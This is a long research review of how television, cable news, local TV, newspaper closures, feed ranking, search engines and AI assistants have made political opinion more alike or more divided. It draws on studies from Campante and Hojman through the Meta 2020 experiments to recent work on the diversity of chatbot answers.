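Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, asked whether television made American politics less polarized. Television reached some counties years later than others, partly because of the Second World War and partly because the government stopped issuing new station licenses between 1948 and the early 1950s. The economists gave each county the ideology score of its member of the House of Representatives, based on votes in Congress, and measured how far that score was from the average of all counties. Each additional year of television reduced the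 distance by about 0.0055. Over two decades, that adds up to 0.11, about one standard deviation of the measure.

Counties therefore became more alike, at least in the politicians they sent to Washington. The gap between the two parties' vote shares also narrowed by about a third of a point for each year of television. But counties can become more alike without voters becoming more alike overall. Suppose two equally large counties vote 70–30 and 30–70, and later vote 60–40 and 40–60. The counties are closer together, but their combined vote is still 50–50, and neighbors within each county disagree more often. The variance between counties falls from 0.04 to 0.01 while the variance within them rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so the total stays at 0.25.

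This study did not survey citizens' opinions. Members of Congress may have moved toward the middle for reasons unrelated to their constituents' opinions, and polarization in the House had been falling since the 1920s, well before television. Campante and Hojman suggest that the media probably amplified changes that had other causes.

### Drawing in people who cared little about politics

Politicians can also become more moderate without any citizen changing their mind. Markus Prior argued this in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), which Campante and Hojman built on. When television offered few channels, people who preferred entertainment still came across some news. They learned enough to take an interest in elections, and they tended to hold milder views than people who sought news out. Once cable and the internet let them avoid the news, many did so and stopped voting, which left elections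 to more committed voters.

For example, imagine that 30 of 100 citizens are at 2 on an opinion scale from 0 to 10, 40 are at 5, and 30 are at 8. If the 40 in the middle don't vote, the variance among voters is 9. If television persuades them to vote, the variance among voters drops to 5.4. The variance among all citizens is 5.4 in both cases, because nobody's opinion has changed.

Turnout helps distinguish the two explanations. If television drew moderates into politics, turnout should rise. If it instead moved people's opinions toward the middle, the parties would follow, elections would seem less important and turnout should fall. Campante and Hojman found that television raised turnout in the counties where the fewest homes had owned a radio, and lowered it where most had. Yet polarization fell least in the poorer and less educated counties, where television should have drawn in the most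 new voters. The yearly decline was about 0.002 in the third of counties with the lowest incomes and 0.012 in the third with the highest. They concluded that changes in opinion explained most of the decline in polarization.

*Media and polarization* (Campante 2013), the published version, reaches the same conclusion about television. The evidence for radio is weaker. In the 2010 version, counties with more radio had less polarization, but only if the stations belonged to a network. This fits Russo's result, but it is a correlation, and station locations were far from random. Turnout rose with radio, which the published version takes as a sign that radio worked partly by drawing people into politics.

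The electoral system matters too. In Campante and Hojman's model, bringing moderates to the polls moves parties closer together in winner-take-all systems, like that of the United States, but further apart under proportional representation.

Many people now see AI summaries without looking for them, much as viewers once saw the evening news. If the summaries interest some of these people enough to vote, surveys of voters could show opinions converging even if opinions across the whole population had not. Researchers would need to survey non-voters as well.

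### A channel with a clear side

The networks of the 1950s kept to the middle ground. Fox News Channel, which began in October 1996, was well to the right of the other main television news sources. Cable companies in neighboring towns added it in different years, often depending on when their owners made a deal with Fox. By 2000 it was available in 20% of the towns studied in *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007).

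"The Fox News Effect" compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where the channel was available, or about 200,000 votes nationwide. Those towns had shown no unusual shift between 1988 and 1996, before Fox News reached them. Republicans also gained about 0.7 extra points there in Senate races, most of which Fox barely covered, so viewers seem to have changed their general political outlook and not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

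DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated a persuasion rate, the share of a channel's non-Republican viewers whom it convinced to vote Republican. The rate was 3 to 8% counting everyone who had watched in the past week as a viewer, and 11 to 28% counting only people who had watched for a full half hour. The range is wide because in 2000 nobody knew precisely how many people watched.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns the earlier study had treated as lacking Fox News had it. Corrected data put the effect at 0.26 to 0.36 points. Their own method used Fox News's channel number, because people watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65. They estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, and they attribute the growth to a larger audience and more conservative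 coverage. The later figures depend on a model of how viewers choose channels and change their views, so they are less certain than the simple comparison for 2000.

A gain in vote share is a shift in the average, and it could leave opinion more or less varied. Suppose a channel at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 moves each viewer a fifth of the way toward itself, in a country whose average opinion is 5. A viewer at 2 moves to 3.2, closer to the average, while a viewer at 7 moves to 7.2, further from it. The effect on the spread therefore depends on who watches. In 2000, the casual audience of Fox News was politically mixed, but its regular audience was much less so. Among people who had watched it in the past week, 38% were Republicans and 29% were Democrats. Among those who had watched for at least half an hour, in a smaller sample from five metropolitan areas, 54% were Republicans and 16% were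 Democrats.

In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people prefer news that suits their views, the news moves them further in the same direction, and their taste for it then grows. With CNN, MSNBC and Fox News all available, this loop could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the one in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, over roughly the same decade. The increase in the survey was fairly small, and the result depends on viewers' taste for like-minded news.

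They found that Fox News would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant, so commercial pressure alone did not decide its position. They also found that if one company had owned all three news channels, its power to sway elections would have been substantially larger than any single channel's. Viewers who switched between the channels would still have heard the same owner's slant.

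### Sinclair's effect on voters

Viewers of Fox News could easily tell what kind of channel they had chosen, but few viewers of local television know who owns the station. Miho (2023), in *Small screen, big echo?*, studied counties where Sinclair had owned a station before the run-up to the 2004 election, when the company began adding conservative national commentary to its local news. Because only the content changed and not the ownership, the study avoids the problem that a chain might buy stations in places already moving to the right.

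In counties exposed to Sinclair, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 2.5 points relative to other counties in 2012 and by about twice that in 2016 and 2020. Miho estimates that Sinclair persuaded 4.7% of its potential audience in 2008–2012 and 14.4% in 2016–2020. The delay suggests that exposure built up over the years, but it also leaves more time for other causes to have contributed. The effect was largest in counties that were losing population and had few college graduates. Many such counties moved toward the Republicans in those years for reasons unrelated to Sinclair, so the estimate depends heavily on how well Miho's controls capture that trend. Transcripts from before 2004 do not exist, so Miho dated the change in Sinclair's broadcasts from company history and press coverage.

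These results show both convergence and division. Before 2004 the Sinclair counties voted about 2 points less Republican than counties without Sinclair, and by 2020 they voted about 2 points more Republican, so the gap had reversed but was about as large as before. Among the Sinclair counties, those that used to vote Democratic moved most toward the Republicans and those that were already Republican moved least, which would have made the Sinclair counties more alike. Individual voters diverged by education. College graduates hardly responded, while people without a degree became more hostile to immigration and more accepting of racial inequality. Support for traditional Republican policies such as smaller government did not clearly rise in either group.

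Matthew Levendusky's *How Does Local TV News Change Viewers' Attitudes?* (2022) measured opinion more directly. People in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate. This is again an average effect, so it does not show whether residents' opinions also became more alike.

### When local news disappears

Broadcasting can also change opinion by weakening other news sources. Local newspapers traditionally bundled their own reporting with national stories from news agencies. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, in *Media Competition and News Diets*, argue that television, which at first concentrated on national news, threatened this arrangement. People who could get national news from television had less reason to buy the bundle, and papers that lost readers might cut their local reporting.

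In *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway compared communities that had lost a newspaper with similar ones that had not. Split-ticket voting, which means choosing one party for president and another for the Senate, fell by 1.9% where a paper had closed. The effect is small, but it suggests that people who lose their local paper turn to national news, where most stories set one party against the other. Voters within each party become more alike, and fewer voters hold a mix of the two parties' positions.

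The same three researchers tested the reverse in *Home Style Opinion* (2021). In July 2019 the *Desert Sun*, a newspaper in Palm Springs, California, dropped national politics from its opinion page for a month and filled the space with local writers and issues. Afterward, politically engaged residents felt less distant from the other party than people in a similar community whose paper had made no change. One newspaper in one month is thin evidence, but it is a rare case in which an editor reduced division by changing the topics covered, without asking anyone to compromise on national politics.

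Assistants could affect local news much as television did. If people stop visiting a local newspaper because an assistant answers their questions, the paper may cut the reporting that the assistant and the public relied on.

### What separated convergence from division

Broadcasts seem to have had much more influence where audiences had fewer alternatives. By 1940 a rural American household could receive about three radio stations and an urban one about ten. Russo's 2020 estimates come from stations more than 112 kilometers away, so they describe small towns and farms, where a network program was often the only program available. When Russo used the signals of all stations, the effect on names seemed to vanish, perhaps because cities offered so many other influences. Fox News also had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels.

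Audiences also converged only when sources carried the same content, as they did on network radio but not on unaffiliated radio. Cable news channels carried different content, and the wider choice let viewers sort themselves into camps. More choice can therefore increase polarization even as it weakens the influence of any one source, because each viewer settles on the source that suits them.

The third condition was an audience that started far from the mainstream, as immigrants did in the 1920s. Such audiences have more room to move, and immigrants had practical reasons to fit in. Formerly Democratic counties likewise moved furthest under Sinclair, although Sinclair's line was not the mainstream. So a source can have a larger effect on people who start further from it, if they keep watching.

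Assistants only partly meet these conditions, because their users can still turn to television, websites and friends. If people start consulting only an assistant, their situation will be closer to that of the farm families with three stations.

Even where all three conditions hold, the result depends on which population one measures. Lemoli (2025), in *Ethnic Media and the Mobilization of Identity*, studied a radio station that local clergy ran in Spain's Basque Country late in the Franco dictatorship to revive the Basque language. Exposure to the station increased support for new radical pro-independence parties. The effect came from formerly Spanish-speaking towns where Basque nationalism had been weak, so it probably narrowed the differences among Basque towns while setting the region further apart from the rest of Spain. An AI assistant that dominated one country's market could likewise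 make opinions within that country more alike while widening the gap with countries where people use a different assistant.

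## What feed ranking and search did to the range of views people meet

A broadcaster sends the same program to everyone in range, but feeds and search engines choose from material that millions of people wrote and can choose differently for each user. They could give everyone a different picture of the world, or lead everyone to the same few sources. Researchers have looked for both effects for more than a decade.

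### How a feed and a search engine rank

Early social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and reorders the whole pool, moving some posts up and hiding others.

A platform typically orders a feed by estimating how likely the user is to like, repost or comment on each post, multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.5, so it appears higher in the feed. The platform then uses the user's reactions to make its next estimates.

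A search engine starts from a question. It has already indexed a large part of the web, and when a query arrives it collects the pages that match and scores them for relevance and standing. Google's original measure of standing, PageRank, gives page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page therefore scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it. The formula doesn't depend on who is searching. Search engines now add many other signals, including the user's location and sometimes their history, which let them personalize results.

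### Two opposite fears

Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, trace how worries about online news changed. Around 2000, scholars expected people to retreat into partisan blogs and niche websites. After Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the worry shifted to algorithms that learn what users like and hide the rest. Other researchers fear nearly the opposite, that a handful of platforms send everyone to the same few national outlets.

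These fears concern different kinds of variety, and the variance formula for groups separates them if we treat each person's reading as a group. Suppose two people read articles whose positions lie on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Reader A sees | Reader B sees | Variance within each person's reading | Variance between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 1 | 9 |
| The same ranked list | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 10 | 0 |
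| The same single article | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both total 10, so the two readers together meet the same range of views in each. Each reader meets the other side's views with the shared list but not in the filter bubble. Only the last row has no variety.

### How isolated people are online

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analyzed what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from ones that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

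These figures classify posts by who posted them, not by topic, so a cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded if the cousin shares the user's political leaning. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues also cite web-browsing records suggesting that relatively few Americans have heavily skewed information diets.

Political news on Facebook is more divided than this average suggests. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, tracked links to political news across 208 million US users. Their segregation index measures how much more conservative the audience is for the news conservatives see than for the news liberals see. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the index at around 0.35 for websites. For example, the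 index would be 0.35 if the typical conservative saw news from sites with a 70% conservative audience and the typical liberal saw news from sites with a 35% conservative audience.

The news people saw was more segregated than the news they could have seen, and the news they clicked on, liked or shared was more segregated still. Both the algorithm and users' behavior seem to have contributed. Pages and groups, which people choose for their content, were more segregated than posts from friends.

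In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic had earlier tried to separate the effects of users' choices and feed ranking among 10.1 million US users over six months. They found that users' choice of friends and their own clicks filtered out more opposing news than the ranking did. The sample included only people who stated a political affiliation on their profile, a small minority who may have been unusually partisan.

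A related fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos. Slides from CEPR (2024) rate the evidence for this as weak or absent, and the evidence that algorithms promote like-minded news as strong to mixed. Overall, the research supports a moderate version of the filter bubble, in which people see much more from their own side but few see only that side.

### The experiments with Meta in 2020

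We can know what people see without knowing whether it changes their minds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 US election.

| What changed | Participants | Duration | What participants saw or did | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, no ranking | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | More political and untrustworthy content, less time on the platform | No significant change |
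| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Much less political news | No significant change, but less knowledge of the news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded share of 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Account switched off | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No feed | Fewer net votes for Trump, but short of the preset threshold for significance |

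The first row comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which tested for changes in positions on issues, political knowledge and affective polarization (dislike of the other party compared with one's own). According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), reshared posts came more often from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, which explains why people who stopped seeing them knew less.

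The like-minded experiment is the most relevant to opinion homogenization because its measures included how ideologically extreme participants were and how consistently they took their own side's positions. If like-minded posts were keeping people's views apart, showing fewer of them should have reduced both. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 combinations of subgroup and outcome. Participants saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to engage with each one they saw.

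These estimates are precise, but the intervention was small and short. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.007 SD every three months. Even if Facebook had caused all of that growth, and three months away from like-minded posts undid three months' worth, the change would be well below 0.019 SD, the smallest the experiment could reliably detect. A null result therefore cannot rule out a slow effect over many years, although Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between new and long-standing users.

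The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so even participants with a chronological feed saw posts that other people had found through the algorithm and reshared. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds measures the effect on those users but misses most of the effect of changing everyone's.

Around the election, Meta also made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed algorithm, which cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to critics quoted by Courthouse News. The control group's feed was therefore temporarily different from the one people normally used. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had influenced which questions the researchers asked.

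The same project's newest result, published in July 2026, is that removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably change beliefs. Most users had rarely seen those sources anyway. A misinformation researcher quoted in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warned that platforms might use the study to exonerate themselves.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

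All of these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of adding an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, recorded which feed each person already used, and then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two, paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed and about 3,800 on the algorithmic one, which was the default.

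For each starting point, the researchers compared people who had to switch with people who stayed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (percentage points) | Algorithm switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans rank highly, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
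| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the middle column are statistically significant. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved them 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Party identification and affective polarization did not change in either case.

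Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common, liberal posts about 3% more common, and posts from political activists 27% more common, while posts from news organizations were 58% less common. Its posts also had almost five times as many likes on average.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists they did not follow, and some users then followed those activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so these users still see the activists' posts when the algorithm is off. Consistent with this explanation, after seven weeks the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts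 than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This would also explain the null result for chronological feeds on Facebook, where the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other traits and got similar results, but could not rule out differences in personality.

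As with Fox News, the effect on the spread of opinion depends on whose views changed. Nearly all of the change appears to have been among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, the algorithm probably moved the parties' supporters further apart on these questions. Results from one platform's algorithm in one summer are also weak evidence about other platforms, since the direction of the effect depends on what the owner and the ranking favor.

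### Turning hostility up and down

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed a narrower part of the feed without X's permission. Beckwith describes the method in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*. A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded, and a language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved those posts up or down. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants had feeds with more, fewer, or the usual number of these posts.

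People who saw less hostile content felt warmer toward the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in affective polarization. They did not find the effect concentrated in any group of users, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

One possible reason Piccardi's extension worked when the Meta experiments did not is that it targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Reducing like-minded content on Facebook only lowered uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half and still left feelings unchanged. The chronological feed also added political content, which might have offset the gain, and incivility is not the same as hostility toward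 the other party.

Warmer feelings do not imply more similar opinions. A Democrat and a Republican could like each other better and still disagree about taxes as much as before.

### How little search results differ between people

Audits of search and news recommendation suggest that these systems more often show people similar content than isolate them in separate views. In 2016, Nechushtai and Lewis asked 168 people to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from their own accounts, and people of different political leanings got very similar recommendations (*What Kind of News Gatekeepers Do We Want Machines to Be?*, 2018).

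*More of the Same?* extended the test to 1,598 people and five platforms: Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. On four days in May 2019, participants signed in, searched for an assigned term ("immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime") and submitted the top three links. Nechushtai and colleagues called the results highly homogeneous if liberals, moderates and conservatives shared at least three of their four most common sources. All five platforms met this standard for all four terms. For "immigration" on Google News, 93.8% of liberals and 85.2% of conservatives got a link to *The New York Times*.

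Location made a little more difference. Google sent people who searched for "state Republicans" to their own state party's website, but otherwise national outlets crowded out local ones. The most common news sources were *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News, so the shared selection was not all from one side. YouTube favored television networks, Twitter favored individual journalists, and Google's ordinary results favored Wikipedia and official websites.

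The audit was limited because only 14.5% of participants were conservative and everyone typed the words the researchers gave them. In ordinary use, someone worried about "illegal aliens" and someone worried about "undocumented workers" would type different queries.

In *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election*, Matter and Hodler (2025) avoided some of these problems by building 150 artificial users in 25 US cities. Each had its own partisan browsing history, and all entered the same election queries every day. Results differed between places with different politics, but much less between left-leaning and right-leaning users in the same place. Google favored local news sites and sites a user had visited before, but did not generally favor sites that matched the user's ideology.

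The pool of sources can also be small. Researchers who monitored Google News in Germany for six days found that eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles, and two of those supplied 37% (Tech Policy Press' *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*). Concentration at the top of the page matters because the order of search results can influence political beliefs, according to earlier experiments cited by Gauthier and colleagues.

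### When an algorithm widens what people see

An algorithm can also show people things their friends never mention. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, followed 18,076 Twitter users from 2014 to 2018, before and after the platform introduced ranking in 2016. They took the posts by members of Congress that these users retweeted, sorted them into 21 topics, and calculated the entropy of each user's mix. Average entropy rose from 0.84 in 2014 to 1.31 in 2017 and then stopped rising. This is equivalent to an increase from about 2.3 equally common topics per user to about 3.7.

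They explain this with a model in which each user's feed mixes two sources:

h = ρu + (1 − ρ)n

Here n is the mix of topics from the accounts a user follows, u is the mix the algorithm expects the user to like, and ρ is the share of the feed the algorithm controls. Suppose a user's friends post 80% about health and 20% about defense, while the user's taste is 10% health and 90% defense. With no algorithm, the effective number of topics in the feed is about 1.6. At ρ = 0.5 the two sources balance and the number rises to 2.0. At ρ = 1 the feed reflects only the user's taste and the number falls to 1.4.

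In simulations with the real posts, diversity was highest when ρ was about 0.12. It fell back to the level without an algorithm at about 0.35 and was lower beyond that. More active sharing raised this break-even point to about 0.52. The model fit the 2018 data best at ρ = 0.50, which would put Twitter close to the higher break-even point.

The real-world evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from simulations. The algorithm launched in a presidential election year. Average retweets per user also rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018, and people who retweet more tend to cover more topics by chance alone. The study also counts topics, not opinions, so a user who retweeted only Republicans on ten subjects would appear diverse.

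### What carries over to a single answer

Much of the variety in these studies survived because users had something to choose from. Two people who get the same ten links can click on different ones, and on Facebook, people's friends and clicks determined much of what they saw. An assistant selects most of the material itself and combines it. The user can still rephrase the question, ask for another view or open the cited sources, but that takes more effort than clicking the next link. Weak filter bubbles in search are therefore poor evidence that assistants will preserve differences in people's views.

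The audits are the closest precedent because an assistant also responds to a query. They suggest that users of one system will get similar material whatever their politics, unless the wording of the question or a memory of past conversations changes the answer. However, seeing the same list of sources is a much weaker form of sameness than getting the same conclusion. Researchers can separately compare the text of an answer with a page of search results to measure whether the answer contains a narrower range of claims.

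The null results from Facebook apply only partly to AI assistants. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that social media is a small share of most people's information and that persuasion is hard during a heated election. Both points apply to assistants for now. But people mostly see things in a feed that they did not ask for, while someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure wants the answer and may be about to act on it. The feed experiments did not test that situation.

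The results from X suggest that researchers would learn more about assistants by studying new users than by taking assistants away from existing ones. If an assistant's early answers changed which sources someone trusts, removing the assistant two years later might have no visible effect. Assistants have no list of followed accounts to preserve that influence, but habits and saved memories could do something similar.

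In Wang and Chang's model, a modest amount of recommendation added topics that a user's friends left out. An assistant might similarly increase variety by giving an unfamiliar argument to someone whose friends and television channel all agree. The gain depends on that person keeping their other sources.

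## How alike the answers of the main assistants are

Assistants give finished answers instead of links, so any variety in what their users read has to come from those answers. One assistant may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and different companies' assistants may disagree. How often either happens depends largely on how the companies build and train their assistants.

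### Where default behaviour comes from

Language models tend to favor claims that are common in their training text. Companies don't publish their training text, but the collections probably overlap a good deal, so rival models are likely to favor many of the same claims.

The developer then trains the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer adjusts the assistant toward answers that score well. In the standard version of this method, the probability of giving answer y ends up proportional to

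p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward model's score, and β sets how closely the model is kept to its starting point. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. The reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though raters prefer it only 60% of the time. In *Consensus machines*, Skeptical Science writes that this stage tends to "collapse many plausible replies into one good, safe, helpful reply".

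Raters may also prefer familiar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays on the same debate, one with an argument that other essays shared and one with a unique argument. The evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, favored the shared argument in 59 to 75% of debates. The companies' own reward models are private and could behave differently.

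AI companies use written policies, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to neutrality, to show raters and engineers what a good political answer looks like. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, link such commitments to growing evidence that models leaned left. They quote the White House, which in January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". If several companies train for balance, their assistants are likely to present the same two sides.

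The company can later change the default without retraining the model, by rewriting the system prompt.

### The range of claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied the claims in AI answers are. The researchers gave 27 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and the Falklands War. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims, exp(H), the measure used earlier for positions in a population.

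Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, produced an effective 2,621 claims per topic, against 3,110 for the search results. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mixes up these two percentages. The real gap is probably larger, because 40 pages sample the web less completely than 200 answers sample a model.

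Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5, released in 2025, made one of the largest gains, so current assistants may have closed some of the gap. Letting a model consult web pages also raised the average effective number of claims, from about 940 to about 1,600. Large models were less varied than small ones, possibly because they memorize more of their training text.

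These totals describe what a whole public could encounter if its members asked in many different ways. A single user reads one answer, or perhaps two or three web pages. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the web's extra variety may be error.

### The same ideas from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in models' answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests modeled on real conversations, using settings that encourage variety. Their main results cover 25 models. To compare answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

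Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both began an iPhone case description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but could not check this.

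Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study's comparison was too easy. Its baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which share neither topic nor vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

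| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20–32% |
| To the same request, as the models gave them | 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models answering the same request, but they still passed the threshold two to three times as often as expected under the stricter comparison.

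The original study also had no human comparison. In its data, about 90% of answers to a request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid participants in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also found that prompts can reduce repetition. When they asked for unexpected imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

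Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, report similar narrowing in two areas of knowledge. When a question had many valid answers, leading models repeatedly gave a few standard ones.

### Arguments about contested questions

Kim and colleagues studied writing closer to politics than metaphors and mottos, comparing AI essays with human essays on the same public debates. The human essays came from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax answered the same questions with no guidance about viewpoint. Another model extracted each essay's arguments and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

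An argument was unique if no other argument in its group overlapped with it. Larger groups contain more chances for overlap, so the researchers calculated how often an argument would have no match in a random sample of m from its group. For an argument that overlaps with d others in a group of n, that probability is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of nine writers shares an argument with one other, it has no match in half of all samples of five, so it counts as half unique.

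| | Human writers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments among *Times* essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| *Times* essays on yes-or-no questions that took a strong stance | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced an argument for keeping essential hygiene while giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or customs that differ between cultures.

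The gap in main arguments probably overstates what readers would lose. Editors invited the human writers, presumably in part because they disagreed, so they were more varied than nine ordinary people would be. The researchers also chose one representative argument per model, which removed the variation within each model's answers. The result for supporting arguments partly avoids both problems because it compares essays that already agree on the main point, but it rests on only 16 debates.

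When the researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible, the share of main arguments that were unique ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. Each model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. Uncommon views are therefore the most likely to be left out, even when a user asks for variety, which most users don't do.

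### Which way the answers lean

Similar answers could pull people toward any position. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, examined the direction of that pull. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the analysis used survey data from the Cooperative Election Study to create simulated users, which were language models playing survey respondents. Burn-Murdoch had them discuss policy and society with the main chatbots and estimated how far each conversation would move them.

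All the chatbots moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left by similar amounts. The pattern held when the chatbot knew the user's political leanings.

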